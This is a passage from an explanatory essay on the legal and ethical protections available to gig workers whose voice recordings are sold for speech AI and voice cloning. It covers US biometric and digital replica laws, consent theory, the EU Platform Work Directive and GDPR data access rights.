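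Pindrop avoided liability for a different reason. BIPA exempts financial institutions that are subject to a federal privacy law, and the judges held that this exemption covered Pindrop's authentication services. A recording platform probably wouldn't qualify as a financial institution, but BIPA also exempts contractors while they work for an Illinois state agency or local government. A platform collecting speech for a city's telephone helpline might try to use that exemption.

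Suppose the worker records in Chicago, the platform is in Seattle, the buyer is in New York, and the files are on servers in Virginia. The platform would cite *McGoveran*, where the callers also spoke from Illinois. The worker could answer that the platform did much more in Illinois than route a call, because it recruited the worker there, set the task and asked for consent through an app on the worker's phone. The worker's argument would be stronger if the app analysed the voice on the phone itself.

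The worker would have more difficulty with the New York buyer. Much like Microsoft, it received a dataset from another company, and any training took place elsewhere. ElevenLabs could make a similar argument. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite the speakers' links to Illinois and the company's sales to customers there, but they cite the sales to show that an Illinois court has power over a New York company, which is a separate question from whether the Act covers what the company did.

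BIPA protects "a person" and does not require that person to live in Illinois. A worker in Nairobi might therefore have a better claim than one in Chicago if the platform collected, stored and sold the Nairobi worker's voiceprint in Illinois and the Chicago worker's elsewhere.

### Texas, Washington and Colorado

Other states restrict biometric data too, but their main biometric laws leave enforcement to public officials.

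| State | Who can enforce the law | Selling a voiceprint |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The person affected | Banned, even with consent |
| Texas | The attorney general | Banned with narrow exceptions, but much AI training is exempt |
| Washington | The attorney general | Allowed with consent |
| Colorado | The attorney general and district attorneys | Banned, though a company may disclose it with consent |

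Texas can impose penalties of up to $25,000 for each violation of its biometric law, but workers cannot sue under it. Google paid the state $1.375 billion over claims that included taking voiceprints through its Assistant, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026). Since January 2026, the law has exempted the use of biometric data to develop or train AI, unless someone uses the system to identify a particular person. A company that trained a general synthesiser on a Texas worker's voice could probably rely on this exemption, but the penalties would apply if it later put the voiceprint to a commercial use outside the exemption.

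Washington's biometric law of 2017 covers voiceprints, but it excludes audio recordings and data that companies generate from them. A speaker embedding comes from a recording, so the law may give a voice worker almost no protection. The state's My Health My Data Act of 2023 does cover voice recordings if software can extract an identifying template from them. It requires a signed authorisation that names the buyer before a sale, and it allows private lawsuits. However, it protects only people acting in an individual or household context, and a platform would argue that someone recording sentences for pay is doing business.

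Colorado's rules, in force since July 2025, define "employee" to include contractors. Employers can require consent as a condition of work only for a few purposes, such as building security and timekeeping. They may also use biometric data in ways an employee would reasonably expect from the job. A Colorado worker who signed up to train a speech recogniser could argue that a synthetic voice falls outside those expectations, but would have to persuade the attorney general or a district attorney to take up the case.

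## Do laws on digital replicas protect gig workers?

Biometric laws regulate the data that software extracts from a voice, while a newer group of laws regulates digital replicas, the statutory term for realistic computer-made versions of an identifiable person's voice or likeness. Some of these newer laws cancel contract clauses that permit replicas. Others let people object to a replica even if they have no contract with the company that made it.

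Legislators mostly had actors and singers in mind, but they wrote the laws to cover any "individual", so the worker in the running example can try to use them.

### Three states that void replica clauses

California passed AB 2602 in 2024, and it is now the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act* and a New York law, which appears on the state's website as the New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas*, date from the same year and follow the same plan. They apply to agreements for "personal or professional services", and a clause fails only if all of these conditions are present:

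- The clause allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have performed in person.
- It does not include a reasonably specific description of how the replica will be used.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose collective agreement expressly covers replicas.

A company can therefore still enforce the clause if any one of these conditions is not met. For example, a worker without a lawyer can still sign away rights to a cloned voice if the terms describe its uses specifically enough.

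Under the California law, either a specific description or proper representation is enough, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) correctly notes. Supporters have made the law sound stricter. Assemblymember Kalra's office (2024), announcing that the governor had signed Kalra's bill, said it ensured that performers both give informed consent and have a lawyer or union representative.

The three laws differ in their exceptions and start dates. California and New York excuse a missing description if the use is consistent with the contract and with the "fundamental character" of the original recording, but Illinois does not. Illinois's law covers only agreements made after 9 August 2024. California's law applies to replica performances recorded on or after 1 January 2025, whatever the date of the agreement. A Californian who accepted a platform's terms in 2020 could therefore still challenge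 a clone made from the old recordings.

New York's law also contains a confusing double negative. It describes a person who was "not" represented by a lawyer "and the licensing terms are not stated clearly and conspicuously" in a signed document. A platform could argue, with some support from this wording, that clear terms in a separately signed document are enough, even if no lawyer saw them. That reading would defeat much of the purpose of the condition.

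### Applying the conditions to a data app's licence

Suppose the worker accepted a licence as broad as Neon's, which allows derivative works in any medium, and the synthesiser company then sells a named clone of the worker's voice.

The worker first has to show that the terms were for a service. Reading scripted sentences for pay probably qualifies. Neon's users have a weaker argument, because they make phone calls they might have made anyway, and Neon could say that it only buys data. The law firm Proskauer notes in *California Enacts Generative AI Law Addressing Digital Replicas of Performers* that California's law could arguably affect contracts for AI text-to-speech services. If so, a company would not be exempt just because it doesn't make films.

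For the law to apply, the licence must also permit a replica. If the platform argues that "derivative works" do not include clones, the law does not apply to the clause, but the platform has no permission to license a clone. It will usually prefer to say that the clause covers cloning, which meets this condition.

The claim is most likely to fail on the requirement that the clone replace work the worker "would otherwise have performed in person". A studio that scans an actor and uses the scan in extra scenes avoids paying the actor for more days. But the worker was reading sentences for a speech recogniser, and the synthesiser company would say it was never going to hire them to narrate advertisements. The worker could answer that the clone reads text aloud, which is what the platform paid them to do. That answer would be more convincing if the platform also offered paid jobs recording voices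 for synthesis, since the worker might have taken one.

A licence for use "in any medium" does not describe the uses of a replica, so the condition about description is easy to meet in Illinois. In California and New York, the platform could rely on the exception for consistent uses. Almost any use is consistent with a licence this broad, which would leave the recording's "fundamental character" as the only real limit. Two hours of neutral test sentences differ in character from an advertisement, but they might sound much like a flat automated announcement.

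The last condition is rarely in doubt. A worker who taps "accept" in an app has no lawyer and almost certainly no union.

Even a worker who meets every condition can only get the clause cancelled, and in California and New York it is void only as it applies to the replica. The laws do not provide for damages. They are useful because they remove the company's main defence to other claims, which is that the worker consented. In New York, for example, the publicity law that Lehrman and Sage used against Lovo requires written consent, and a void clause would be weak evidence of it. California's law also does not affect exclusivity terms, so a platform could lose the right to clone a voice but keep its exclusive rights to the recordings.

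### Rights against the replica itself

Tennessee's ELVIS Act has been in force since July 2024. According to AGORA's database copy, *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)* (2024), the Act gives every individual a property right in their voice, including a simulation of it. A company is liable if it makes someone's voice available to the public knowing that the person did not authorise the use. This applies even if the use is not an advertisement, so the Act avoids the doubt about whether New York's publicity law covers a cloned voice sold as a product.

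The Act also covers anyone who distributes software whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a particular, identifiable person's voice without authorisation. A file that contains only the worker's cloned voice could qualify, but a synthesiser with hundreds of stock voices, or a zero-shot model that imitates the voice in any clip a customer uploads, probably would not.

Illinois amended its Right of Publicity Act to cover replicas from January 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0836* forbids anyone to distribute a recording with "actual knowledge" that it contains an unauthorised replica. It keeps an older rule that a business needs written consent to use a person's identity, including their voice, for commercial purposes. The person doesn't have to be famous or to have earned anything from their identity. The knowledge requirement could protect a synthesiser company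 that believed the platform's assurances, at least until the worker objected in writing.

Consent does not have to specify particular uses under the digital replica laws of Tennessee or Illinois. A company facing a claim in either state would cite the platform's licence as consent, and the worker would have to argue that the licence did not authorise cloning. In Illinois, the worker could also argue that the state's separate contract law voids the licence clause.

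The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would do more about vague licences. Under the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee reported to Congress in June 2026, a licence for a living adult's replica is valid only if it is in writing, is signed, and includes a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. It can last no more than ten years. Workers would not need to show that the clone replaced any work or that they had no lawyer. A licence under a collective agreement that addresses replicas is exempt from these rules.

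A company that knowingly released an unauthorised clone would owe at least $25,000 for each work containing it, or more if the worker's losses and the company's profits from the clone were higher. People could not sell the right itself during their lifetime, and a bankruptcy court could not take it from them.

However, the bill covers conduct under a licence only if the parties signed it after the bill became law. Workers' existing terms would therefore not be covered, and platforms would have a reason to collect broad licences before then. After a valid licence expired, a company could still use replica recordings that the licence had authorised. The bill also does not cover replicas that stay inside a company, because liability depends on making them available to the public.

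The NO FAKES Act has now appeared four times in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the latest version on 18 June (Manfredi, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*, 2026). On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt by its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, to pass it on the Senate floor (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). It had not become law by early December and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the term ends in January 2027.

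Denmark has taken a different approach by putting protection against deepfakes into copyright law. Its culture minister proposed a bill in October 2026 that would ban sharing lifelike digital imitations of someone's voice or appearance without consent, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). *Denmark's unique deepfake law* (Olson, 2026) presents it as a tool for individuals to get material taken down under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That could help a Danish worker whose clone appeared on social media, though removing a video does not stop a company from generating another.

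The table shows where each law stood in early December 2026 and the test it uses to decide whether something is a replica of a person.

| Law | Status | What makes it a replica of someone's voice |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 927 | In force | It is "readily identifiable" as that person's voice |
| Illinois, Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act | In force | A reasonable observer would believe that the person "and no other individual" is performing |
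| New York, replica contracts | In force | A layperson could not readily tell it from the real voice |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | In force | It is readily identifiable and attributable to a particular person |
| Illinois, Right of Publicity Act | In force | A reasonable person would believe it imitates that particular person's voice |
| NO FAKES Act | Bill, blocked on the Senate floor | It is "readily identifiable" as that person's voice |
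| Denmark | Needed parliament's approval in October; Olson already calls it a "law" | It is a lifelike imitation of the person |

### Whose voice does a synthetic voice resemble?

All these tests require a link to one person, which can be hard to prove even for someone with a well-known voice. David Greene, the former radio host, is suing Google over a voice in NotebookLM, a research tool that can turn documents into a podcast-style conversation. Google has said the voice comes from a professional actor it hired.

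In October, the judge overruled what Coats calls Google's demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss. This let the case continue but did not decide whose voice it is. Greene and Google could both be accurately describing what they know. Google might have hired an actor who happens to sound like Greene, or chosen the actor because of the resemblance. The voice would sound the same either way, so records of how Google cast the actor and trained the model would be better evidence than a listener's judgment.

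Greene can call on people who listened to him for years to identify his voice, but the worker in the running example only read sentences into a phone, and perhaps only relatives and friends would recognize the voice. It is unclear whether a voice known to so few people is "readily identifiable" under California or Tennessee law. New York's test is easier for unknown speakers to meet, because a layperson who had never heard of the worker could compare a real recording with the clone. Illinois's contract law is the least helpful, since a company could defend itself by finding someone else who sounds just as much like the clone.

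The NO FAKES bill explicitly makes fame relevant. A company is not liable for a replica if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the person either has no public recognition or has a voice with no commercial value. This exception would probably not defeat Greene's claim. It could defeat the worker's, but the worker would have one advantage over Greene. The platform's licence shows that the synthesiser company bought the worker's recordings, which makes a coincidence harder to believe.

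### Voices made from many people

A company can also avoid copying any one person by averaging the speaker embeddings of *n* workers to create a stock voice. If the embeddings are equally long and unrelated, the cosine similarity between the new voice and any one contributor is 1/√*n*. With two workers it is about 0.71, just above the 0.7 that Lee and colleagues required of their clones. With three it falls to 0.58, and with 10,000 to 0.01.

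The true figures would be higher, because people of the same sex and accent tend to have similar embeddings. People also do not hear voices the way software compares them. But the calculation shows how quickly one contributor's voice can become undetectable as more voices are blended. At $18 each, 10,000 workers would have earned $180,000 in total for 20,000 hours of speech, and probably none of them could show that the resulting voice was theirs.

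These laws do not cover training that never produces a recognisable voice. The ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES bill regulate replicas and tools aimed at particular people. The bill expressly protects the makers of other tools from liability for replicas that their customers release. If a customer used a general model to clone a worker's voice from a social media clip, the worker would have to bring any claim against the customer. Laws on replicas also give little help to the narrators suing Google and Meta over AI development, unless the software imitates them.

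### Should the law stop at recognisable voices?

There are good reasons to stop there. Fraud, false endorsements and embarrassment all depend on someone mistaking the synthetic voice for a real person's. No one owns a pitch, accent or rhythm of speech, either. If everyone whose recordings had slightly shaped a model could forbid its use, one person could block a screen reader for blind people, and courts would have to trace influences that engineers cannot measure.

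But a pleasant synthetic voice with no identifiable source can take a narrator's next job as easily as a clone can, and that narrator may be one of the people whose recordings were used to make it. A recognition test also protects well-known voices best, and companies can easily avoid it by blending voices. It usually helps only after a product has been released, when the worker can no longer refuse or ask for more money.

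A recognition test is easiest to justify when the speaker's claim is against a stranger, who made no promise to the speaker and may not know the speaker exists. It is much harder to justify between a worker and the platform that wrote the terms, because the platform can tell workers at the start whether it will license their recordings for speech synthesis.

California considered a rule of that kind. As introduced, the California Legislature's *CA AB2602* also covered clauses that allow a company to train generative AI on someone's voice and likeness. Under that wording, a gig worker could have challenged a vague training clause without proving that any synthetic voice sounded like them. The enacted law omits training clauses, so a court would have difficulty interpreting it to cover them. The California Assembly's analysis records that the Motion Picture Association, which represents film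 studios, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and that a committee proposed to adopt many of the association's requests. This does not prove that the studios had the training rule removed.

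## Can a worker meaningfully consent to uses nobody can yet describe?

Data protection law and research ethics both expect people who consent to know what they are agreeing to, choose freely, agree to something reasonably specific, and be able to withdraw. A platform that tells workers it will license their recordings for speech synthesis gives them a chance to refuse, but a worker who accepts may still misunderstand the use, need the money too much to refuse, or have no way to withdraw.

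Consent matters because it permits something that would otherwise wrong the person. In *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003), the philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed out that someone can agree to an action under one description without agreeing to everything it involves. A worker who agrees to "speech AI" has not necessarily agreed to have their voice cloned, even though voice cloning is a kind of speech AI.

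People often agree to broad categories, as a platform could point out. Someone who lends a friend a car for the weekend does not approve each road, but can picture most of what might go wrong. LibriVox's early volunteers could not have pictured voice cloning, and a longer consent form would not have helped.

The worker in the running example has a simpler complaint. Any platform can describe speech synthesis today, and this one left it out.

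### What professional voice actors understood

Even people who license their voices for a living can misjudge what they sign. *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* reports interviews of about an hour each with 20 American voice actors who had 4 to 20 years of experience. One was the original male voice of a large technology company's voice assistant. His contract covered use "in any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity", and no lawyer had read it for him.

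One worker learned from his daughter and a friend that other companies were renting his voice. It had appeared in commercials, explainer videos and a video game, and he was paid nothing extra for these uses. He could tell from the phrase "now known or unknown" that there might be unexpected uses, but not what they would be or how much to charge for them.

Careful reading would not have helped some of the other actors. One had a "No-AI" clause for a video game, but the developers never saw it and synthesised the voice. Another described an audiobook contract with an attached exhibit that allowed voice replication. The publisher signed the exhibit, but the actor never saw it.

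These are the actors' own accounts, and they cannot show how often such things happen. The study's table of incidents lists some cases more than once and includes a feared scam that had not taken place.

Tanusree Sharma, who led the interviews, later worked on a much larger collection of cases. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, combined three sources:

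- 569 incidents from four databases, including two run by American authorities;
- 2,221 Reddit posts and comments;
- 1,067 reports that 187 people in the United States submitted through an online tool.

Two researchers independently labelled the risks in a fifth of each source, compared their labels, and then divided up the rest. Their agreement score, Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They found 82 specific risks in six broad categories, such as "Individual Rights, Labor, & Commercial Integrity".

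Sharma and colleagues also describe two ways harm spreads. In "training data exploitation", companies train models on audiobook or game performances, and the models may then replace the actors. In "consent erosion", harmless-looking fan imitations of celebrities make unauthorised copying seem normal, and eventually ordinary people are copied too. The second idea is plausible, but the researchers say their taxonomy does not measure causes, severity or prevalence. The 187 people submitted nearly six reports each on average, and could include incidents they only suspected. More than half of them were voice actors.

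### What crowd workers understand

Neither project asked people who read sentences for an app what they thought they were agreeing to. Sharma and colleagues recruited members of the public through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in online studies, so some participants may do similar work. But the researchers asked them about incidents involving synthetic voices, not about platforms' terms.

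Research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks, comes closer. In *"Our Privacy Needs to be Protected at All Costs"* (2017), Xia, Wang and colleagues surveyed 435 of its workers, whose concerns included scams, profiling and the combining of data from different tasks. In *Privacy, Power, and Invisible Labor on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2019), Sannon and Cosley interviewed 14 workers about requests for personal information. The workers considered the pay, the client, the purpose and how sensitive the request seemed. Some protected themselves by abandoning tasks or giving false answers.

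These workers cared about purpose, so a task description that omits a planned use leaves out information they would probably have considered. Voice workers also have fewer ways to protect themselves, because giving a false age is much easier than faking a voice. But neither study tested whether workers understood that a client might resell their data.

Most people probably do not read the terms. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms that gave the company their first-born child. Workers have more at stake than students joining a free website, but their reading time is unpaid. At $9 an hour, spending 20 minutes on a platform's terms costs the worker in the running example $3, a sixth of the pay for the job.

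Even a worker who reads the consent request carefully cannot learn who will buy the data if the platform has not yet found a buyer. Under the EDPB's guidelines on consent, the request must name any other company that wants to rely on the consent, so it cannot cover a buyer found later. A voice synthesiser company that bought the data later would have to ask the worker directly or find another legal basis.

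### Is a gig worker free to refuse?

Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, regulators and courts must take "utmost account" of whether a company makes a contract conditional on consent to data use that the contract does not require. Under Recital 43, in the preamble, such consent is presumed not to be free, as is consent given when people cannot agree to some uses and refuse others. The recital also rules out consent as a legal basis where there is a clear imbalance of power.

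Suppose the platform offers the job only to workers who tick a box allowing "speech recognition and any other AI purpose". The platform can deliver recordings for a recogniser without permission for synthesis, so the consent to synthesis is presumably invalid. The EDPB gives a similar example, a photo-editing app that works only for users who agree to location tracking for advertising.

The platform would answer that it is buying data, so permission to use the data is the point of the contract, not an extra condition. That is a fair answer for the use it described. As with the contract basis, though, mentioning other uses in the terms does not make them necessary.

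The EDPB considers only whether people can get the company's own service without consenting, according to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data law. So it would not help the platform to point out that the worker could have used a different app.

European regulators are especially doubtful about consent at work. For most workplace data processing, "the lawful basis cannot and should not be the consent", according to guidance quoted in SCL's *WP29 Updated Guidance on Consent*. National Law Review describes the EDPB's 2020 guidelines as a slightly updated version of that guidance. The Article 29 Working Party (WP29) explained in an earlier opinion that employees can seldom refuse freely because they depend on their employer. It intended that opinion to cover employment relationships without a formal employment contract, and mentioned the growth of freelance work.

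The law firm Birketts says employers can still use consent if they can show that people have a real choice. In one EDPB example, an employer whose office is going to be filmed offers equivalent desks elsewhere to anyone who does not want to appear. A recording platform could similarly ask about synthesis separately and offer the same jobs to workers who say no.

How closely a gig worker resembles an employee depends on how much they need the platform. An employee who refuses may fear losing their whole income, while someone who declines an $18 task can often take another. But a worker who earns most of their money through one app may worry that refusing will mean fewer invitations later. In the V.O.I.C.E. reports, a member of the public who had heard of companies harvesting voices in fake remote interviews wrote, "I do worry, but again, I do need a job."

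### The Platform Work Directive

According to the preamble to the EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), platform workers' consent "cannot be assumed to be freely given", because workers often cannot refuse or withdraw it without harming their relationship with the platform. Platforms therefore should not rely on consent to process workers' personal data.

The directive's data rules protect self-employed people as well as employees. They apply wherever the platform is based, as long as the work takes place in the EU. That would help a worker in Lisbon who records for an American platform with no European office and may not be covered by the GDPR.

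Under the directive, a company counts as a "digital labour platform" if it provides a service at least partly online at a client's request, organises paid work as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The preamble mentions microwork platforms, which split jobs such as tagging into small tasks. An app that hands out sentences and automatically scores the recordings fits this description well. Neon could argue, as it could under California's replica law, that its users are not working for it. Common Voice would fall outside the directive because its contributors are volunteers.

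However, the statement about consent appears only in the preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties by itself. The binding limits are in Article 7, which restricts how platforms may use automated systems that monitor workers or support decisions about them. For example, a platform may not use someone's biometric data "to establish that person's identity by comparing that data to stored biometric data" of people in a database. Article 7 does not forbid platforms to rely on consent.

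| What the platform does with its software | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Compares a new worker's voice with all stored voices to catch duplicate accounts | Banned |
| Compares a worker's voice with that worker's own earlier sample at login | Allowed if the GDPR and other laws permit it |
| Infers workers' ethnic origin from their speech | Banned |
| Scores a recording and refuses to pay for it | Allowed, but the platform must give written reasons and review the decision on request |
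| Sends finished recordings to a synthesiser company | Probably outside Article 7 |

The last row is uncertain because legislators mainly had in mind data that is a by-product of work, such as a courier's location. A voice worker's recording is both the product and the evidence of how well they did the job. Article 7 applies when the app scores the recording, because it is evaluating the worker's performance. But it may not apply when the platform licenses the same recording, since the platform is then neither monitoring the worker nor making a decision about them.

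Article 9 may be more useful to the worker. It requires a platform to tell workers who receives the personal data that its monitoring systems process, including through any transfer. If every recording passes through automated scoring, the worker could argue that the platform must disclose which companies, or at least which kinds of company, later buy the recordings. The platform would reply that the rule covers only data it shares for monitoring, and the wording allows either reading.

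The preamble also defines "biometrics-based data", which includes data from voices that "may or may not allow or confirm the identification" of a person. A speaker embedding computed for synthesis would easily fit that definition. But Article 7 uses the GDPR's narrower definition and bans only identification against a database, so the broader definition adds little protection here.

If regulators judge resale by the preamble's view of consent, the platform in the running example could not make an incompatible use lawful by getting the worker's agreement. Even a worker who would happily accept another $100 for synthesis could not validly agree to that through the platform. The synthesiser company might still be able to ask the worker directly, since the worker does not depend on that company for jobs.

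Most workers in the EU cannot yet rely on the directive. Governments had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026, but only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). The day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Under settled EU case law, a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so the worker in Lisbon must rely on the GDPR until Portugal acts.

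A new treaty could eventually help workers elsewhere. In June 2026, the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted Convention No. 193, which covers platform workers whatever their employment status (Eurofound, 2026). The convention includes safeguards for workers' privacy and personal data, according to The Online Citizen's *ILO adopts landmark convention on decent work in the platform economy* (2026). A worker in Nairobi would benefit only if Kenya ratified the convention and put it into practice.

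### Broad and dynamic consent in medical research

Medical researchers have debated consent to unspecified future uses for decades. Biobanks store blood, tissue and health data for studies that nobody has designed yet. Many ask donors for broad consent, which means agreeing to a category of future uses rather than to one specific use. UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 people this way.

In *Coding and Consent* (2004), an article about a planned Icelandic health database, Vilhjálmur Árnason objected that consent becomes less informed as it becomes more general. *Should Donors Be Allowed to Give Broad Consent to Future Biobank Research?* (2006), by Hansson, Dillner and colleagues, defended broad consent provided that the biobank handles personal information safely, donors can withdraw, and an ethics board approves each new study. It also argued that allowing people to give broad consent respects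 their autonomy more than forbidding it.

Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Consent*, proposed keeping in touch with donors through an online service, where donors could learn about new research and change their choices. Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg had already criticised this approach in *Broad Consent Versus Dynamic Consent in Biobank Research* (2013). They worried that it would shift ethical review from committees to individuals, and that frequent contact might lead donors to expect medical benefits for themselves. They preferred broad consent with better communication.

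In a dispute in Arizona, a consent form was broader than the explanation given with it. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe gave blood for what they understood to be research on diabetes. The form mentioned "behavioral/medical disorders", and researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migrations. In 2010, the university's governing board paid 41 members $700,000 and returned the remaining samples. The worker in the running example also heard about one purpose, though the terms may have allowed many.

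Hansson and colleagues accept broad consent for biobanks under conditions that speech data platforms do not meet, so a platform cannot cite biobanks to justify its own use of broad consent. No ethics board reviews what a speech data buyer plans to build. A biobank can refuse researchers access to its samples, whereas a platform earns money by licensing copies and may lose track of them. The GDPR's preamble lets people consent to broad areas of scientific research when researchers cannot yet state the exact purpose, but only if the research follows recognised ethical standards, so an ordinary commercial licence would not qualify.

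"AI development" is also a less informative category than "medical research". Most biobank donors want to help medicine, so "medical research" tells them roughly what their samples will support. "AI development" could mean a captioning tool for deaf people or a synthetic narrator that competes with the worker for jobs. A voice clone also imitates one person, whereas medical studies usually publish results about groups. But genomes are more sensitive than voices in some ways, since they can reveal disease risks and information about relatives.

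Dynamic consent, in which people approve or refuse each new use of their data, may suit voice platforms better than biobanks. The platforms already have apps for contacting workers and could pay them for each new permission. But a worker who needs money may accept every request, so repeated requests would give workers more information without making them freer to refuse.

### Consent that cannot be withdrawn

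The less a company can tell people about future uses when it collects their data, the more they need to be able to withdraw consent later. Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, though withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. According to the preamble, consent is not freely given if withdrawing it would harm the person.

Neon's irrevocable licence and Neevo's warning that workers who withdraw may owe lost profits are hard to reconcile with this standard. The companies can answer that they rely on a contract, and that contracts normally bind people who change their minds. That answer is reasonable when both sides knew what they were exchanging, but less so when workers learn of the use only after the deal is final.

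### Why workers might choose to sell broad rights

Some workers would probably accept a broad licence even if they fully understood it. Many people have no plans to sell their voice elsewhere, and $18 today may matter more to them than a small chance of trouble in five years. Photographic models sign releases that let stock agencies license their pictures for uses nobody has thought of yet. It would be odd to treat gig workers as less capable of making this decision.

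Restrictions may also reduce the income of the workers they are meant to protect. A platform that can license recordings only once may pay less, offer fewer jobs, or stop recruiting in countries with strict laws. If platforms stop recruiting there, speech recognisers will continue to work badly for people with local accents.

These arguments are strongest when workers can see the price of the extra rights. Suppose the platform pays $18 for recordings it will use only for recognition, or $30 if the worker permits any later use. If a clone would cost the worker $4,000, the lowest licence fee in The Recording Club's range, the extra $12 is worth taking as long as the chance of a clone is below 0.3%. The expected loss is $4 at a 0.1% chance and $40 at 1%.

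The worker has almost no way to tell which of these figures is more accurate. The platform knows who its customers are and what they usually build, so it can make a much better estimate. Platforms also rarely offer two prices, so a worker who accepts a single broad licence has shown only that they preferred the job to no job.

### Why agreement may not be enough

The usual objection is that poor workers have no real choice. Defenders of broad licences reply that an offer of paid work adds to a person's options, and that taking it away leaves them worse off. That is true, but the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can be voluntary, benefit both sides and still be exploitative, because one side takes an unfair share. Minimum wage laws address this problem by changing the terms of work without forbidding it. A law on voice data could similarly ban certain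 clauses and leave the job available.

Asking workers to accept unknown risks is harder to defend. People accept uncertain dangers at work, but they can usually quit when they learn more, and workplace injury laws often entitle them to compensation. A worker who has granted a permanent licence to clone their voice can do nothing when a new use appears. If the risk has no clear upper limit, nobody can show that a flat fee covers it.

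Each worker's decision also affects others. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models markets in which one person's data reveals something about other people. In the model, the price of data falls and people share more than is good for them as a group. Speech data can work in a similar way. Once a platform has recordings from 10,000 people with a particular accent, the next speaker adds little to the platform's speech model and has little bargaining power. Narrators who never agreed to anything may also lose work to the finished synthesiser.

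Competition alone is a weak reason to void a worker's agreement, because nearly every new product takes business from someone, but it is a better reason to let workers negotiate together. According to the preamble of the European Union's directive, the European Commission considers that collective agreements on working conditions between platforms and self-employed people who work alone fall outside the EU's ban on cartels. Voice workers could argue that later use of their recordings is one of those conditions, and jointly ask for a higher price or a ban on clones, neither of which a single worker could obtain.

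Broad licences are easiest to justify for general models, which one worker's recordings affect only slightly. An adult who knows that a platform will license recordings to train such models, including synthesisers, can reasonably consent without knowing each product. Advance permission for any future clone is much harder to justify, because the possible harm falls on one identifiable person and may be permanent. By the time a company wants to clone that person's voice, it can also describe the use and ask for consent.

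## What can a worker still do after the recordings are sold, leaked or trained on?

A worker who was not asked for permission may not learn that a synthetic version of their voice exists until a friend recognises it in an advertisement. By then, the recordings may have passed through several companies. In Europe, the worker's best first step is to formally request their data from the platform.

### Finding out who has the recordings

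Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask a company whether it holds their personal data and get a free copy. The company must also explain why it uses the data, how long it expects to keep it, where it came from and who has received it. The company normally has one month to answer, and can take two more if the request is complex.

The list of recipients is the most useful part of the response to a data access request for a voice worker. The GDPR refers to "recipients or categories of recipient", so a platform might answer only that it sells to "AI companies". In January 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the Austrian postal service that people can insist on the names. A company may give categories instead of names only if it cannot identify the recipients or can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The worker in Lisbon could make the platform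 name the synthesiser company, and then send that company a request.

The synthesiser company might reply that its files carry codes instead of names. Under Article 11, a company that cannot tell whose data it holds does not have to answer, unless the person supplies enough information to be identified. The worker could ask the platform for the code on their files. They could also send a new voice sample for comparison, but that would give the company more of their voice when they may want it to delete what it already has.

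A careful request for data would mention speaker embeddings and transcripts as well as audio, since the company might otherwise search only for sound files. A platform might also refuse to name its customers, claiming that the list is a trade secret. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court largely rejected similar arguments from the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, whose drivers had asked for data about themselves.

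American workers have weaker rights. Californians can ask which categories of company bought their data, but they generally can't ask for the companies' names. The Illinois biometric law gives people no right to see their own voiceprints, so a worker there may have to sue to make the platform produce its records.

### The complaints against Scale AI

Companies do not always answer. On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000 freelancers, who write prompts and rank AI systems' answers.

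The five EU privacy complaints that noyb filed over Scale AI's Outlier platform each concern one worker. They allege that Scale AI used tracking software, repeatedly checked workers' identities and ignored requests for data. Four contributors requested data and got no answer, according to Popular AI. The requests matter even though Outlier's main business is text, because Scale AI may collect audio or video recordings to check workers' identity and skills, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), which cites the company's privacy policy. Scale AI may keep identity-check data for up to two years after a worker's last contact with it.

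Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said it does not sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models. If that is correct, an Outlier worker's access request should reveal no sales, but the worker can check this only if the company answers.

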